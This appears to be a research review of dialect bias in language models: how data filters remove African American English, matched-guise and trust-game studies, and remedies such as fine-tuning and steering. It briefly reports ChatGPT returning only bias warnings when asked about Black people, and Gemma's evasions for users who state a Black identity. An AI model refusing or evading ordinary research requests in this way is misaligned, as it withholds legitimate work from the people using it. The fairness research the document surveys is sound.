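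Deas and colleagues deliberately left "stereotype" undefined because they wanted personal reactions and expected people to differ. Personal reactions are reasonable to study, but the 24.5% figure is therefore an average of judgments that three people made by their own standards, and three other native speakers might produce a very different number. The finding that much of this text is not ordinary speech by AAE speakers is better supported.

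### Why filters remove AAE

Developers discard so much web text that even a filter's mild preference for one way of writing could change the text a model is trained on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a widely studied corpus, retains 2.1% of the web text in the original pool.

The bluntest filter is a block list, which deletes every page containing a listed word. C4's list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. It cut the documents classified as AAE from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. Those documents include many lyrics and false matches, so 37% is only an approximate removal rate for AAE itself. The list also changed how common different AAE grammatical features were in the remaining documents. Omitting "is" or "are", a very common AAE pattern, was the most frequent feature before filtering and much less frequent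 afterwards.

Most newer filters are models that give each document a score. Deas and colleagues tried 16 filters on equal numbers of AAE and mainstream documents from RedPajama-v2, and 13 of them gave the AAE documents lower average scores, which makes removal more likely. The reasons differ by type of filter:

- Language filters estimate whether a page is in English. A filter that has seen mostly mainstream English can be less sure about AAE.
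- Toxicity filters learn from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and people disproportionately label AAE as toxic.
- Quality filters often learn to tell a "good" set of texts, such as Wikipedia, books or pages linked from Reddit, from ordinary web pages. What they learn to recognise is largely edited prose, which is nearly always in mainstream English.
- Some filters ask a language model to rate a page, for example for its educational value.

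Developers also tend to choose filters by how well the resulting model does on standard benchmarks. These benchmarks contain little AAE, so filtering it out doesn't lower the model's scores.

The explanation about edited prose does not account for all the results. Two of the three filters that did not disfavour AAE used Wikipedia as their model of good text, but other filters built with Wikipedia did disfavour AAE. The false matches may explain this, since a page listing rappers' names could resemble an encyclopedia entry.

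That possibility affects the whole comparison. For this test, Deas and colleagues used documents to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, the annotators had found AAE features in less than a third of such texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAE" documents were search-term lists or adverts, which a good filter should remove. The mainstream documents were also longer, averaging 785 against 510. The number of documents a filter would delete can't be inferred from a lower average score, because it depends on where the developer sets the cut-off.

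A further test used more reliable examples of AAE, drawn from transcribed conversations, tweets and song lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, so filters don't treat all AAE alike. The test had no mainstream texts for comparison. Few conversation transcripts of this kind exist online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect AAE's representation more than the filters do.

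*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) provides better-matched evidence by comparing how well nine base models (pretrained only) predict the same reasoning problems written in AAE and in standard American English. Every model predicted the AAE version less well. The average gap was 0.56 in −log *p*, so tokens in the AAE version typically received about 57% of the probability that tokens in the standard version did. Some filters discard text that a simpler language model predicts poorly. Yang didn't test filters, but the result suggests why such a filter would disfavor AAE even when the meaning is the same.

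It is not yet clear how much developers would lose by filtering less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, models trained on the unfiltered pool initially performed worse than those trained on filtered text but later caught up, and larger models caught up sooner.

### Filters and mentions of other groups

Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers for harmful content once a chatbot is in use. They ran these systems on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin. The Shutterstock filter is the block list of sexual words that C4 used, Hatebase is a list of slurs, and Dolma and HateBERT are classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The table gives the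 percentage of sentences that each system flagged for each group mentioned.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma (filter) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
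| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the systems over-flag transgender people, women and Central Americans. The three guardrails share this pattern even though Meta, Alibaba and an academic team built them with different definitions of harm. Among the filters, only the list of sexual words shows the pattern clearly, and the slur list flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people.

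These rates can also be seriously misleading, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. As an invented example, suppose a crawl contains 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The sexual-word list flags 19 sentences about group A and 50 about group B, and the other filters flag one more about A and 50 more about B. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is 95% for A and 50% for B, even though the list flagged more than twice as many sentences about B.

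The sexual-word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, not 99.3% of all sentences mentioning them. A rate this high might come from one kind of repeated text, such as sexual advertising. A fair comparison needs the flag rate among all sentences that mention each group.

To judge whether the flags were mistakes, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One, from a piece about music, described how badly audiences in the early 1970s took a Black woman singing about sex. The researchers had included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be the hard cases, so the percentages may not hold for flagged text in general. The students agreed on 85% of decisions (kappa = 0.46).

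Meanwhile the filters often missed explicit hate speech. A filtered corpus can therefore lose harmless mentions of a group and still keep hostile ones.

### Changing the data and retraining the model

None of this shows that a skewed corpus makes a model treat anyone differently. Yahia and colleagues come a step closer by comparing models with their own training data. They measured how strongly two words go together in a corpus by pointwise mutual information:

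PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a pair of sentences calling Italy full of "lazy" or "diligent" people, the researchers compared the PMI of "Italy" with each adjective. The more the corpus favoured the stereotyped word, the more the model tended to favour the stereotyped sentence. This correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first few thousand steps. Some third feature of the text could still be causing both.

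Few researchers have tested the cause directly by changing a language model's pretraining data, as Brunet and colleagues did for word vectors. *Pythia* (2023) describes an early experiment that swapped gendered pronouns in the pretraining data and found no major loss of accuracy. *Rewriting History* applies the idea to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each test sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun, and the model must work out whom the pronoun refers to. Before the change, the models did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the profession.

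The researchers found documents that mentioned the relevant professions, changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender, and repeated a short stretch of pretraining on the edited text. For comparison, they also retrained on the unedited text, and they ran everything three times because identical runs gave slightly different results. Training on the edited text shrank the gap in both models, for professions associated with men and for those associated with women. This is direct evidence that pretraining text causes a bias in a modern language model. But the retraining took place early in pretraining and lasted only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would survive the rest of training.

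*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found that balancing gender in the training corpus reduced small models' gender bias. It also tested filtering. About 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus were toxic or hateful, and removing them all lowered the models' bias scores significantly, by more than removing the same number of harmless sentences did. In another run, randomly swapping references to race and gender throughout the corpus reduced bias more than balancing gender alone.

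The toxicity result complicates the case against filters because removing hostile text seems to help, but toxicity filters also tend to score African American English lower. The bias tests in the BabyLM experiments compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, so they would not detect the loss of a dialect. Bias scores could therefore improve even if the model learned less about how some people write.

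Larger comparisons have not found a consistent effect of filtering. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of data. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter scored highest raised the share of stereotyped choices on one benchmark by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. In a separate set of smaller models that differed only in their random starting point, scores on the same benchmark varied by 3.94 points, so chance alone can produce differences as large as the apparent effects of filtering.

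None of these experiments varied the amount of AAE in a corpus or measured whether a model judges a person to be honest, so the link between scarce AAE and how models judge people who write it is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it by adding ordinary AAE writing to an open corpus, retraining the model, and comparing how it judges the same statement in AAE and in mainstream English. Yang, who trained no models, names controlled training experiments as the next step.

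Researchers have shown that models treat AAE as unusual. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes models that continue an AAE tweet with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than the equally valid "Imma stay in my room". In Yang's study, rewriting a problem in AAE lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, more than randomly deleting or swapping letters did. A scarcity of AAE in pretraining data would explain these results, but so might later training.

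Human feedback training usually relies on a reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models frequently scored AAE texts below matching mainstream ones and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user wrote in AAE. The models' scores also matched human preferences less well on AAE. Yang tested ten reward models and got more mixed results, with scores slightly favouring standard English on some kinds of problem and AAE on others. In one family of models, the direction reversed after further training of the underlying model.

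Deas and colleagues could not examine the closed corpora behind the leading commercial models, so they included open corpora built to imitate them. Even a perfect imitation would leave out the models' later training, which companies also mostly keep private.

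## Dialect experiments: judging character from how a person writes

A person's writing can hint at their race even when nothing else in a document does, and people judge character by such hints. In an experiment by Dunbar, King and Vaughn, participants found a Black speaker less trustworthy, less educated and more criminal when the speaker gave an alibi in African American English than in mainstream English. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models also judge people by their dialect.

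### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists study attitudes to speech with the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models and called their version matched guise probing. It works like this:

1. Take a tweet in AAE and a version of it in mainstream English. One of the AAE tweets begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy".
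2. Put each version into the same unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each of 37 trait words, such as "lazy" or "honest", as the next word.
4. Compare each word's probability after the AAE version with its probability after the mainstream version, and average the result over all the pairs.

The outcome for a trait word *x* is an association score:

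*q*(*x*) = average of log [ *P*(*x* after the AAE version) / *P*(*x* after the mainstream version) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the African American English (AAE) version of a tweet and 0.002 after the mainstream version (these numbers are invented). The ratio is 2, and the word's score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.69. A positive score means that AAE makes the word more likely. Because the score depends on a ratio, a word doesn't score higher just because it is common. The prompt never mentions race, so any stereotype that appears is covert.

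Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so Hofmann and colleagues used nine prompts. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the study, lists the prompts and the results for each model.

The 2,019 pairs came from an earlier project in which crowd workers translated AAE tweets into mainstream English. Some pairs differ in vocabulary or meaning as well as grammar. In one pair, "finna", which means "about to", was mistranslated as "finally". In another, the AAE tweet contains the n-word and the translation uses "guy".

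Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on 2,000 tweets that did not form pairs. This is less controlled but closer to real use, because two job applicants' posts would differ in topic as well as dialect. Paired and unpaired tweets gave similar trait scores for three of the models, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.83. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was only 0.19, mainly because it linked AAE to words such as "musical" and "artistic" in the paired tweets but not in the unpaired ones.

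The researchers tested 12 model versions: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only GPT-4's five most likely words, so the researchers had to leave it out of several analyses.

### Which stereotypes the dialect triggered

The trait words come from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans chose, from a list of 84 words, the five that best described a group. Hofmann and colleagues kept the 37 words that every model represents as a single token. Nobody designed the list to measure trust, but several of the words concern qualities that bear on it: integrity ("honest", "loyal", "faithful"), benevolence ("kind", "generous", "cruel") and competence ("intelligent", "efficient", "ignorant", "stupid").

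For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five words most strongly linked to AAE were the same: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". For GPT-3.5 they were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious", and for GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

These lists are clear evidence of a stereotype about competence. The evidence about integrity is weaker because it rests mostly on the word "suspicious", which can describe someone who distrusts others as well as someone whom others distrust. The 37 words don't include "dishonest" or "unreliable", and the smallest version of T5 even had "faithful" and "loyal" among its top five.

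To compare the models with people, Hofmann and colleagues used existing ratings of how favourable each word is, from −2 to 2. By this measure the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that the Princeton studies recorded, including those from 1933. The participants in 1933 most often described African Americans as "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". The older models' lists also include "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid", but have "dirty" and "rude" in place of "musical" and "religious".

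This result is striking, but it compares two different measurements. The people in 1933 described a race by name, while the models responded to tweets. The association score is also highest for the words whose probability AAE raises most compared with mainstream English, whereas the participants chose words they thought fitted. A fairer test would be to ask people today to describe the writers of the same tweets.

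When Hofmann and colleagues named the race instead, with prompts such as "A person who is black tends to be", the answers were much more favorable. GPT-4's top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A test that only names the group would therefore have detected no problem in GPT-4.

### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues used the same method to test which of 84 occupations the models linked to each dialect. AAE made the models slightly less likely to name any of the occupations. The jobs least linked to AAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, require a degree, while the most linked included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Across the models, the strength of a job's link to AAE explained about 19% of the variation in prestige between jobs.

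This result comes mainly from the older models. For GPT-3.5, Hofmann and colleagues found no significant relationship between AAE and prestige (*p* = 0.3), and they could not run the prestige analysis on GPT-4.

They also set up imaginary trials. One prompt stated that a person was accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement, and ended with "He should be". The researchers then checked whether the model leaned more towards "convicted" or "acquitted", after adjusting for how it leaned without any statement. Another prompt stated that the person had committed first-degree murder and offered a choice between life and death. These are the percentages of harsh outcomes:

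| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, mainstream | Death, AAE | Death, mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| All models | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

The gap in convictions was widest in the two newest models, at 18 points for GPT-3.5 and 14.5 for GPT-4. However, one of the smaller versions of T5 and the smaller version of RoBERTa reversed the pattern in sentencing and chose the death penalty significantly more often after reading mainstream English.

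The trials are very artificial. To isolate the effect of dialect, Hofmann and colleagues gave the model tweets unrelated to any crime and no real evidence to weigh. A strong alibi or a clear fingerprint might well outweigh that effect. The tweets, such as a remark about bad dreams, also contain no claim about the crime that a court could believe or disbelieve. The experiment therefore shows that AAE pushes models towards harsher outcomes, but not whether they find an AAE speaker's testimony less credible. The human experiment with the alibi came closer to testing that.

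### Model size and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues found a stronger covert stereotype in GPT-3.5 than in the GPT-2 models, which are smaller and had less training. They measured its strength as the average association score of the words that people applied to African Americans in 1933, minus the average score of the other trait words. GPT-3.5 had the highest value of the models tested, 0.187, which means that switching to AAE raised the probability of the stereotypical words by about 21% relative to the others. GPT-2's values were around 0.09, or about 9%.

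Hofmann and colleagues concluded that larger models have stronger covert stereotypes and weaker overt ones. Their figures for individual models support this unevenly. The strength of covert stereotypes rose from 0.005 in the smallest T5 to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa. In GPT-2 it hardly changed, ranging from 0.087 to 0.105, although the largest version is 13 times the size of the smallest. The only model in the top size class was GPT-3.5, which had also been trained with human feedback.

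Within each model family, the larger versions were better at predicting AAE text, but no family became less prejudiced with size. A model can therefore get better at predicting AAE without linking its speakers to more positive words, which casts some doubt on the idea that models misjudge AAE speakers because AAE is scarce in training corpora.

To test the effect of human feedback training, the researchers compared GPT-3, which lacked it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had it. Strength is measured as above, and favourability is the average rating of the top five words.

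| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotypes, strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Overt stereotypes, favourability | −0.221 | 1.047 | Yes |
| Covert stereotypes, strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | No (*p* = 0.3) |
| Covert stereotypes, favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | No (*p* = 0.6) |

The published article gives GPT-3's overt favourability as 0.221, without the minus sign that appears in the preprint. The negative figure fits the reported statistical test better, and also fits GPT-3's top overt words, which included "aggressive" and "lazy".

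The gap between overt and covert favourability grew from about 0.9 to about 2.1, almost entirely because the overt stereotypes improved. Hofmann and colleagues are right that human feedback training widened the gap, but their test doesn't support the claim in their discussion that models with this training show stronger covert prejudice. The test also doesn't prove that covert stereotypes stayed the same, since it used only nine prompts per model and could have missed a moderate change. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

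In either case, a company that tests a model only with prompts that name racial groups would see a large improvement, even though the model's responses to the dialect would be about as negative as before.

### Rival explanations

Hofmann and colleagues tested two explanations for the stereotypes about AAE that don't involve race, and concluded that neither was adequate. They used texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, to test whether models react badly to any dialect, and texts that contained random noise to test whether models react badly to any text that breaks the rules of edited English.

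Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, cite a study in which models also associated more negative traits with several German dialects than with standard German. Models may therefore be prejudiced against non-standard speech in general, with an additional prejudice against African American English.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of AAE separately, including "be" for habitual actions, "ain't", "finna" and the omission of "is". Each one made stereotypical words more likely, though by very different amounts. They also used a program to insert AAE grammar into ordinary sentences. In GPT-3.5, the stereotype was more than twice as strong for sentences with at least three AAE features as for sentences with one (0.174 against 0.072). Loose translation can't explain this, because the program changed only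 the grammar. But the result would also fit a bias against errors in general, and the evidence against that explanation comes from the tests with noisy text.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice to pretraining. Web text includes "mock ebonics", parodies of AAE that make fun of its speakers. GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3 all showed the prejudice without any human feedback training, which is good evidence that it arises earlier. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that it then survives because filters and human feedback target open racism, and because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Their account is plausible, but they did not test whether retraining a model without these parodies would weaken the stereotypes.

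### Dialect bias in newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on newer models. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 15 short self-introductions in mainstream English and made an AAE version of each by applying a fixed list of grammatical features. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about the texts and their writers. The table shows how much AAE changed the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the models.

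| Judgment | Change with AAE (percentage points) | Models that rated AAE lower |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 of 19 |
| Credible message | −14.2 | 14 of 19 |
| Financially responsible | −5.8 | 16 of 19 |

The effect has clearly outlasted GPT-4. It has also become easier to see in one respect, because Törnberg's models explicitly gave worse ratings, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had to look for the effect in the probabilities of single words. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the most extreme, linking 22% of the AAE introductions to prison and none of the mainstream ones. The newest models in the test came out in 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones, which may do better.

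The credibility result is the most relevant to trust, but it is among the smaller and less consistent ones, and it comes from only 15 pairs of texts. The larger gaps for tone and education are harder to interpret. Törnberg argues that nothing in AAE itself justifies a lower rating. That is a good objection to calling its speakers uneducated or less intelligent. But words such as "ain't" and "gon'" are also informal, and professional tone is partly a matter of formality. A comparison with casual mainstream English would separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

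The format may have enlarged the gaps too, because a forced yes-or-no answer can exaggerate a slight preference, as in the word association tests. The models also read the texts in batches of ten from both dialects, which let them compare the two.

Törnberg found a very different pattern when he signalled race through first names. On average, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points, although the difference was not significant in any single model. He also asked the models whether the person was trustworthy, and only one of the 76 comparisons with white names on that question was significant, for Hispanic names in one model. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily spot, a lower score for a Black name, and left the reaction to dialect mostly untouched.

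### Stated identity and dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) also compared stated identity with dialect, but as features of the user. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man and a sales executive. In others the user gave no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE or in Singlish, a variety of English from Singapore.

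Gemma failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white. With the instruction in AAE, the corresponding difference was only 0.6 points. Qwen never failed in this way.

In Haq and Saldías's audit, about 98% of these failures were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt, and only about 2% were outright refusals. Haq and Saldías call the failures refusals and conclude that safety training reacts to explicit identity words but misses dialect. The audit makes that conclusion less certain, because a model that asks for more text may have misunderstood an oddly worded request. The AAE condition also depended on a single instruction that the researchers wrote with a language model's help, so its wording could have affected the results.

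They also measured how negative the answers were compared with the original Wikipedia text. Answers were slightly less negative for users who said they were Black and slightly more negative for users who wrote in AAE, but both effects were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these measures shows how a model rates the user's character, but the results fit the broader finding that a model can respond differently to a group's name than to its dialect.

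### Comparing two people side by side

An employer drawing up a shortlist may ask a model to compare applicants instead of scoring each one alone. Kondapally and colleagues tested whether comparing them makes dialect bias worse. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini the same 2,019 tweet pairs that Hofmann and colleagues used. Each model rated the two versions of a tweet either in separate prompts or together in one. The ratings ran from 1 to 5 and covered 12 traits in opposite pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity or politeness and rudeness.

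The main measure was Cohen's *d*, calculated here as the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated the two versions in separate prompts, all three rated the mainstream versions better on average. Most effects were small or medium. The effect for articulation was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69, and the effect for determination was below 0.2.

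Presenting the two versions together generally widened the differences, most of all for DeepSeek-V3, whose average effect grew by about 52%. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. The test is also harsher than a real shortlist because dialect is almost the only difference between two texts with the same meaning, while real applicants differ in experience and much else. The study shows that comparison can amplify a dialect stereotype, but not that it reduces trust, because none of the 12 traits is honesty or trustworthiness.

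Kondapally and colleagues then labeled each tweet with its dialect. In side-by-side prompts, this made the differences larger for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers present this result as contrary to that of Hofmann and colleagues, who found overt stereotypes milder than covert ones. But both findings can be true, because the experiments measured different things. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues showed the model the label and the AAE tweet together.

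They also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the mainstream version. When the model rated tweets separately, the differences shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. The paper's introduction and results section are inconsistent about which traits improved. In side-by-side ratings, the differences shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Telling the model to be fair worked better in some cases, but the results varied from run to run.

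### Steering models away from mainstream English

Another remedy changes the model's internal calculations while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applies it to models' tendency to continue AAE text in mainstream English. The study tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 AAE tweets that Gemini had translated.

The preference for mainstream English was common but not universal. When the models chose between two ways to continue a text in African American English (AAE), Phi-4 picked mainstream English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 picked AAE 63.4% of the time. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for mainstream English. Dialect also affected how the models labeled a tweet's mood. Among tweets that got the same label in two AAE versions, 13% to 48% got a different label in mainstream English, depending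 on the model.

Most of this research uses tweets or texts that researchers have rewritten. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes a more natural test, based on recorded interviews with AAE speakers from several regions and generations. One task tests whether a model adapts to an AAE speaker when it continues the conversation.

The remedy, called activation steering, changes a model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of tweets to calculate the average difference between the activations for AAE and mainstream English. They then added a multiple of that difference to the activations in four layers while the model was running, without further training.

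Steering raised the share of AAE texts that the models continued in AAE by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 points for fine-tuning. The models still continued mainstream text in mainstream English about as often as before. Three native AAE speakers who didn't know which continuations came from the steered model judged the steered ones the better match to the dialect in 73.0% of comparisons, and the originals in 9.8%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because, before steering, Gemma 3 chose AAE only 42.9% of the time in this test, compared with 63.4% in the earlier one, although both drew on the same collection of tweets.

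The researchers did not test whether steering changes how a model judges the character of someone who speaks African American English (AAE). Steering moves the model's activations towards those that AAE text produces, and those activations may also carry the negative stereotypes. A steered model could therefore write better AAE and still rate its speakers as less credible.

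## Trust games: warmth, competence and who gets money back

The dialect experiments scored one trait at a time, so they don't show how traits such as "lazy" and "suspicious" combine when someone decides whether to rely on a person. In 2002, the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues introduced a widely used theory of how they combine, called the stereotype content model. According to this model, people who meet a stranger want to know whether the stranger means well (warmth) and can act on those intentions (competence). A stereotype places a whole group on both scales.

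Splitting each scale into high and low gives four quadrants. Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023), in *STEREOMAP*, summarise the emotions and behaviour that psychologists have linked to each one in surveys of Americans:

| Stereotype | Example | Typical emotion | Typical behaviour towards the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Middle-class people | Admiration | Helping and associating |
| Warm but incompetent | Elderly people | Pity | Helping, but also neglect |
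| Competent but cold | Rich people | Envy | Associating, but also attack |
| Cold and incompetent | Homeless people | Contempt | Harassment and neglect |

Groups in the bottom row fare worst because they face both active harm, such as harassment, and passive harm, such as neglect. Ignoring what someone reports is closer to neglect than to harassment, so these groups could lose credibility without anyone being openly hostile to them.

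Warmth is broader than honesty. Surveys usually measure it with words such as "friendly" and "good-natured" as well as "sincere" and "trustworthy", so a warmth score combines benevolence and integrity with sociability.

### Where models place marginalised groups

Jeoung and colleagues asked three models to rate how American society views various groups, on scales from 1 to 5. The models were OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, and Google's Bard. A program then sorted the groups into five clusters with similar ratings. All three models produced a cluster low in both warmth and competence that included homeless people, as Fiske's survey had. They disagreed about Black people. The table gives the average ratings of the cluster that contained them:

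| Who gave the ratings | Competence | Warmth | Some other groups in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Fiske's survey | 3.16 | 3.14 | Blue-collar workers, Muslims, gay men |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.02 | 3.33 | Men, disabled people, poor people |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.22 | 2.68 | Homeless people, disabled people, Native Americans |
| Bard | 3.49 | 4.18 | Elderly people, disabled people, gay men |

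GPT-3.5 rated Black people as cold and incompetent, the combination the theory links to contempt, while Bard put them among the warmest groups. Jeoung and colleagues also asked the models about emotions. All three gave the cold and incompetent cluster the highest ratings for contempt, as the theory predicts, but they also gave it the highest ratings for pity, which the theory links to groups that seem warm.

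Because these prompts were about what society thinks, a model that accurately describes American prejudice gets the same score as one that is itself prejudiced. The ratings therefore show that the models have learned the stereotypes, but not that they act on them.

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 7B similar questions about seven groups: women, men, heterosexuals, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and nonbinary people. The four minority groups scored lower on competence, and bisexual and nonbinary people also scored lower than most groups on warmth. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 arranged the groups much as people did but rated every group higher. Gemini's pattern was different.

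When the models described groups in their own words, GPT-3.5's five most frequent words for heterosexual people included "trustworthy" and "honest". Neither word was in the top five for any other group in any of the three models. GPT-3.5's words for nonbinary people were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive", which are all compliments, but none refers to honesty. Human participants' most common words for nonbinary people included "confused", "weird" and "weak".

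Some of the models' politeness may come from chat training. For *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked three models for up to 50 characteristics that Americans associate with each of 87 groups. They scored the words about morality from −1 (such as "dishonest") to 1 (such as "honest"). In an earlier survey, people's words had averaged −0.09. The base version of Llama 3, which has no chat training, averaged −0.14, while the two chat models, ChatGPT and Mixtral, averaged 0.30 and 0.45. The comparison is only suggestive because these are different models, not one model before and after chat training.

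ChatGPT's average also leaves out Black people. When Nicolas and Caliskan asked about this group, ChatGPT returned only warnings about bias, so the researchers had to drop the category.

They also found that warmth and competence together covered only 54% to 63% of the characteristics. The rest concerned things like social status, beliefs, appearance and health. Groups with the same warmth score can also differ in how often warmth comes up. In a companion study, *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (2024), ChatGPT described welfare recipients and unemployed people as about equally cold, but a larger share of its words for welfare recipients concerned warmth. A model's descriptions may therefore bring in character more readily for one group than for another.

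All of these models are now old. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the residents of each of China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight traits, one of them trustworthiness. Trustworthiness ratings varied less between regions than ratings of any other trait, but the highest and lowest regions were still at least 1 point apart on the five-point scale in every model, and 1.9 points apart in one.

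Di and colleagues then made the models choose between two people who differed only in their home region. On the question about trust, three of the six models each had one region whose residents they always chose and another whose residents they never chose. As in the word association tests, the forced choice may have exaggerated slight preferences.

The models' choices also conflicted with their warmth ratings. The models tended to rate people from richer regions as more competent but slightly less warm, yet they favoured those people when choices about trust, cooperation and romance were combined. The average correlation between a region's income and how often the models chose its residents was 0.72.

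### How the trust game works

The trust game measures behaviour by how much money two players send each other. Each starts with $10. The sender gives some of their money to the responder, and the experimenter triples that amount. The responder then decides how much to return, if any. If the sender gives $5, the responder receives $15 and might send back $6.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, describe the responder's behaviour by the return ratio:

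*r* = *y* / (3*x*)

Here *x* is the amount sent and *y* the amount returned, so in the example *r* is 6/15, or 0.4. Senders break even when *r* is one third. In games between people the average is 0.372, so sending money is slightly profitable on average.

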